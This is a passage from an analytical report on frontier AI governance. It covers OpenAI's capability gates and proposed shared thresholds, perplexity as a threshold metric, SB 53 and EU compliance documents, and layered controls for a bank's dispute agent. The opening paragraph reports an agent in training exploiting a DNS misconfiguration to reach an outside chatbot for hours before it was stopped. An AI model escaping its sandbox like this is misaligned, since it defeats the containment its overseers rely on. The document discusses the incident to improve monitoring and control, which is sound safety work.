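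An incident on 20 September shows why response speed matters. An agent in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

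OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking, so a faster stop would have helped only if that person had been ready to order it. Automatically stopping a model when it reaches the internet is therefore probably the more valuable change. Its false alarms are also more disruptive, because they halt the job before anyone can judge whether the alert matters.

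The gates have delayed products. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

### One threshold for every developer

A developer that stops at its own gate can fall behind one that doesn't. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and they want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

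To judge when a model has reached a threshold, they suggest using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

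Two developers' perplexity figures may not be comparable, because perplexity depends on how each model splits text into tokens. If two models give the same passage the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −2,000, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of e², or 7.4, while one that splits it into 800 has a perplexity of e^2.5, or 12.2. The first looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring per character on the same unpublished text. A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity could stay the same while the danger grows.

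OpenAI wants the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence needed to pass. An agreement would also need to settle who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair as long as developers can raise the limits whenever they feel more confident, but it would be less fair if an outside body had to agree. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked for public institutions to have a larger role. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance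 of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment, and promises proposals on pacing AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan on the same day, including the 14-day wait before a new model helps improve its successors. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, sees Anthropic as more concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it becomes. Limits on speed and capability could work together, but each is easier to evade alone. A developer could respect a speed limit and still, after enough years, build something nobody can control. It could also stay below a capability limit but advance so quickly that it reaches the next limit before reviewers have finished with the previous one.

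### When the law asks for a document

California and the EU already have rules under which developers document how they make deployment decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a published framework and a report with each new frontier model, and normally gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk.

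OpenAI (2026) announced its response to both on 28 May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Its new compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts models into capability tiers, and the upper tiers for cyberattacks closely match High and Critical. But it covers smaller disasters, those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which the older framework has no thresholds, although OpenAI still calls most of its work on these two risks exploratory.

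The same document also includes conventional compliance measures. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and with three related standards for cloud services and privacy. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines how controls were designed and whether they worked over a period of months. These audits can support a claim that a model's weights would be hard to steal, but they don't test whether a paying customer can persuade the model to help with a weapon.

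Legal requirements could turn capability frameworks into checklists. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a framework exists, a report came out on time and a certificate is current, but experts need weeks to decide whether a model belongs in the second or third tier. An official with little time will probably focus on the paperwork rather than the tier, much as examiners came to expect yearly validation because it was easy to check.

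SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises three outside tests takes on that risk, but it can avoid it by promising to consult experts "as available and appropriate", as OpenAI does. The penalty is also small for a large company. The hypothetical developer that would lose $120 million by delaying its model for three months would not wait just to avoid a $1 million fine.

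Part of OpenAI's document, however, works like a safety case, and a company that takes its duties seriously has to keep thinking about a model after approving it. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it must also revise a model's report if later training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Under the EU rules, it must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

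With two frameworks, OpenAI can use the legal document as a minimum and experiment with stricter practices in the other. But a compliance office could maintain the legal document while engineers ignore it, as Power described in other industries. Regulators could find out which is happening by picking a listed condition that has since been met and asking what the company did about it.

### The dispute agent at a combined gate

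The bank can build a similar gate from parts it already has. It keeps a minimum set of controls, reviews the agent again when something important changes, starts with a small share of disputes, and removes controls that have become useless. The costs below assume that staff time costs $40 an hour, that an employee needs 5 minutes to check a decision and 12 minutes to settle a dispute alone, and that the agent refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims.

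| Layer | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls | Listed failures, and large losses from some unlisted ones | Small errors that every control allows | 300 hours of checking a month, or $12,000 |
| Review after a change | Old failures that return, and new abilities that weaken a control | Changes nobody announces or detects | About 150 hours, or $6,000, per full review |
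| Limited start | Failures that appear only with real customers | Very rare failures, and ones that staff don't recognise | $256,000 in delayed savings over four months |
| Retirement rule | Controls that use up time without adding protection | The value of a control against a failure that hasn't happened yet | About 10 hours, or $400, per control |

The fixed controls are the eight the bank chose for its trial. Most of their monthly cost comes from rechecking all 3,000 refused claims and 600 of the refunds. No argument in the safety case can replace these controls, however good the model's test results are. Keeping them will sometimes waste money, but it also prevents a persuasive manager from getting an exception to the refund limit.

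The doubts stated in the safety case determine when the bank reviews the agent again. The triggers are a new model version, wider permissions (including access to a new database or a memory that carries over between cases), and the developer's own assessment. If the developer's system card places a new version above a threshold for cyberattacks, the bank should have skilled testers repeat the attempts to open loan and payroll records, even if the agent's job has not changed. The bank also needs its nightly comparison of settled disputes, because the developer may change the model without calling it a new version.

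A full review for every small update would soon become a formality. The bank could rely on the nightly test for minor fixes and reserve the 150-hour review for changes that affect a sub-claim. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the bank can require an employee's approval for every refund until the review is finished. Two weeks of manual approval would cost about $12,000, so the bank has a good reason to negotiate for advance notice.

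A limited start of six months at 1,000 disputes a month would give the bank a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 disputes, but staff would have to settle the other 54,000 disputes, at a cost of $432,000. The bank would do better on most counts with 1,000 disputes a month for two months and then 3,000 a month for two more. After those 8,000 disputes, the chance of seeing the failure would be 98%, and staff would have settled only 32,000 disputes, at a cost of $256,000. However, the failure would harm four customers on average instead of three.

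The faster schedule works less well for failures that build up over time. If the agent's notes take five months to turn into an unwritten policy, a four-month trial will miss it however many disputes the agent handles. The bank should therefore keep tracking refusals by type of merchant after the trial ends.

Finally, each control has an expiry date, and its owner has to justify renewing it. Suppose employees compile a weekly list of late cases by hand, and the bank has since bought software that sends an alert for each one. The list's owner can plant late cases to see whether the software catches them. If it catches all of the first 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of late cases. If it catches all of the first 300, the upper limit falls to 1%, and the bank can reasonably stop compiling the list.

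A control should not be removed just because it has caught nothing. After three years without a catch, the failure it guards against may be impossible or only rare, and the Nimrod team had 30 years of flights to reassure them. The control's owner should have to show that the failure can no longer occur or that another control catches it. The refund limit and the off switch should stay even if they never seem to do anything, because they also limit the damage from failures nobody has thought of.
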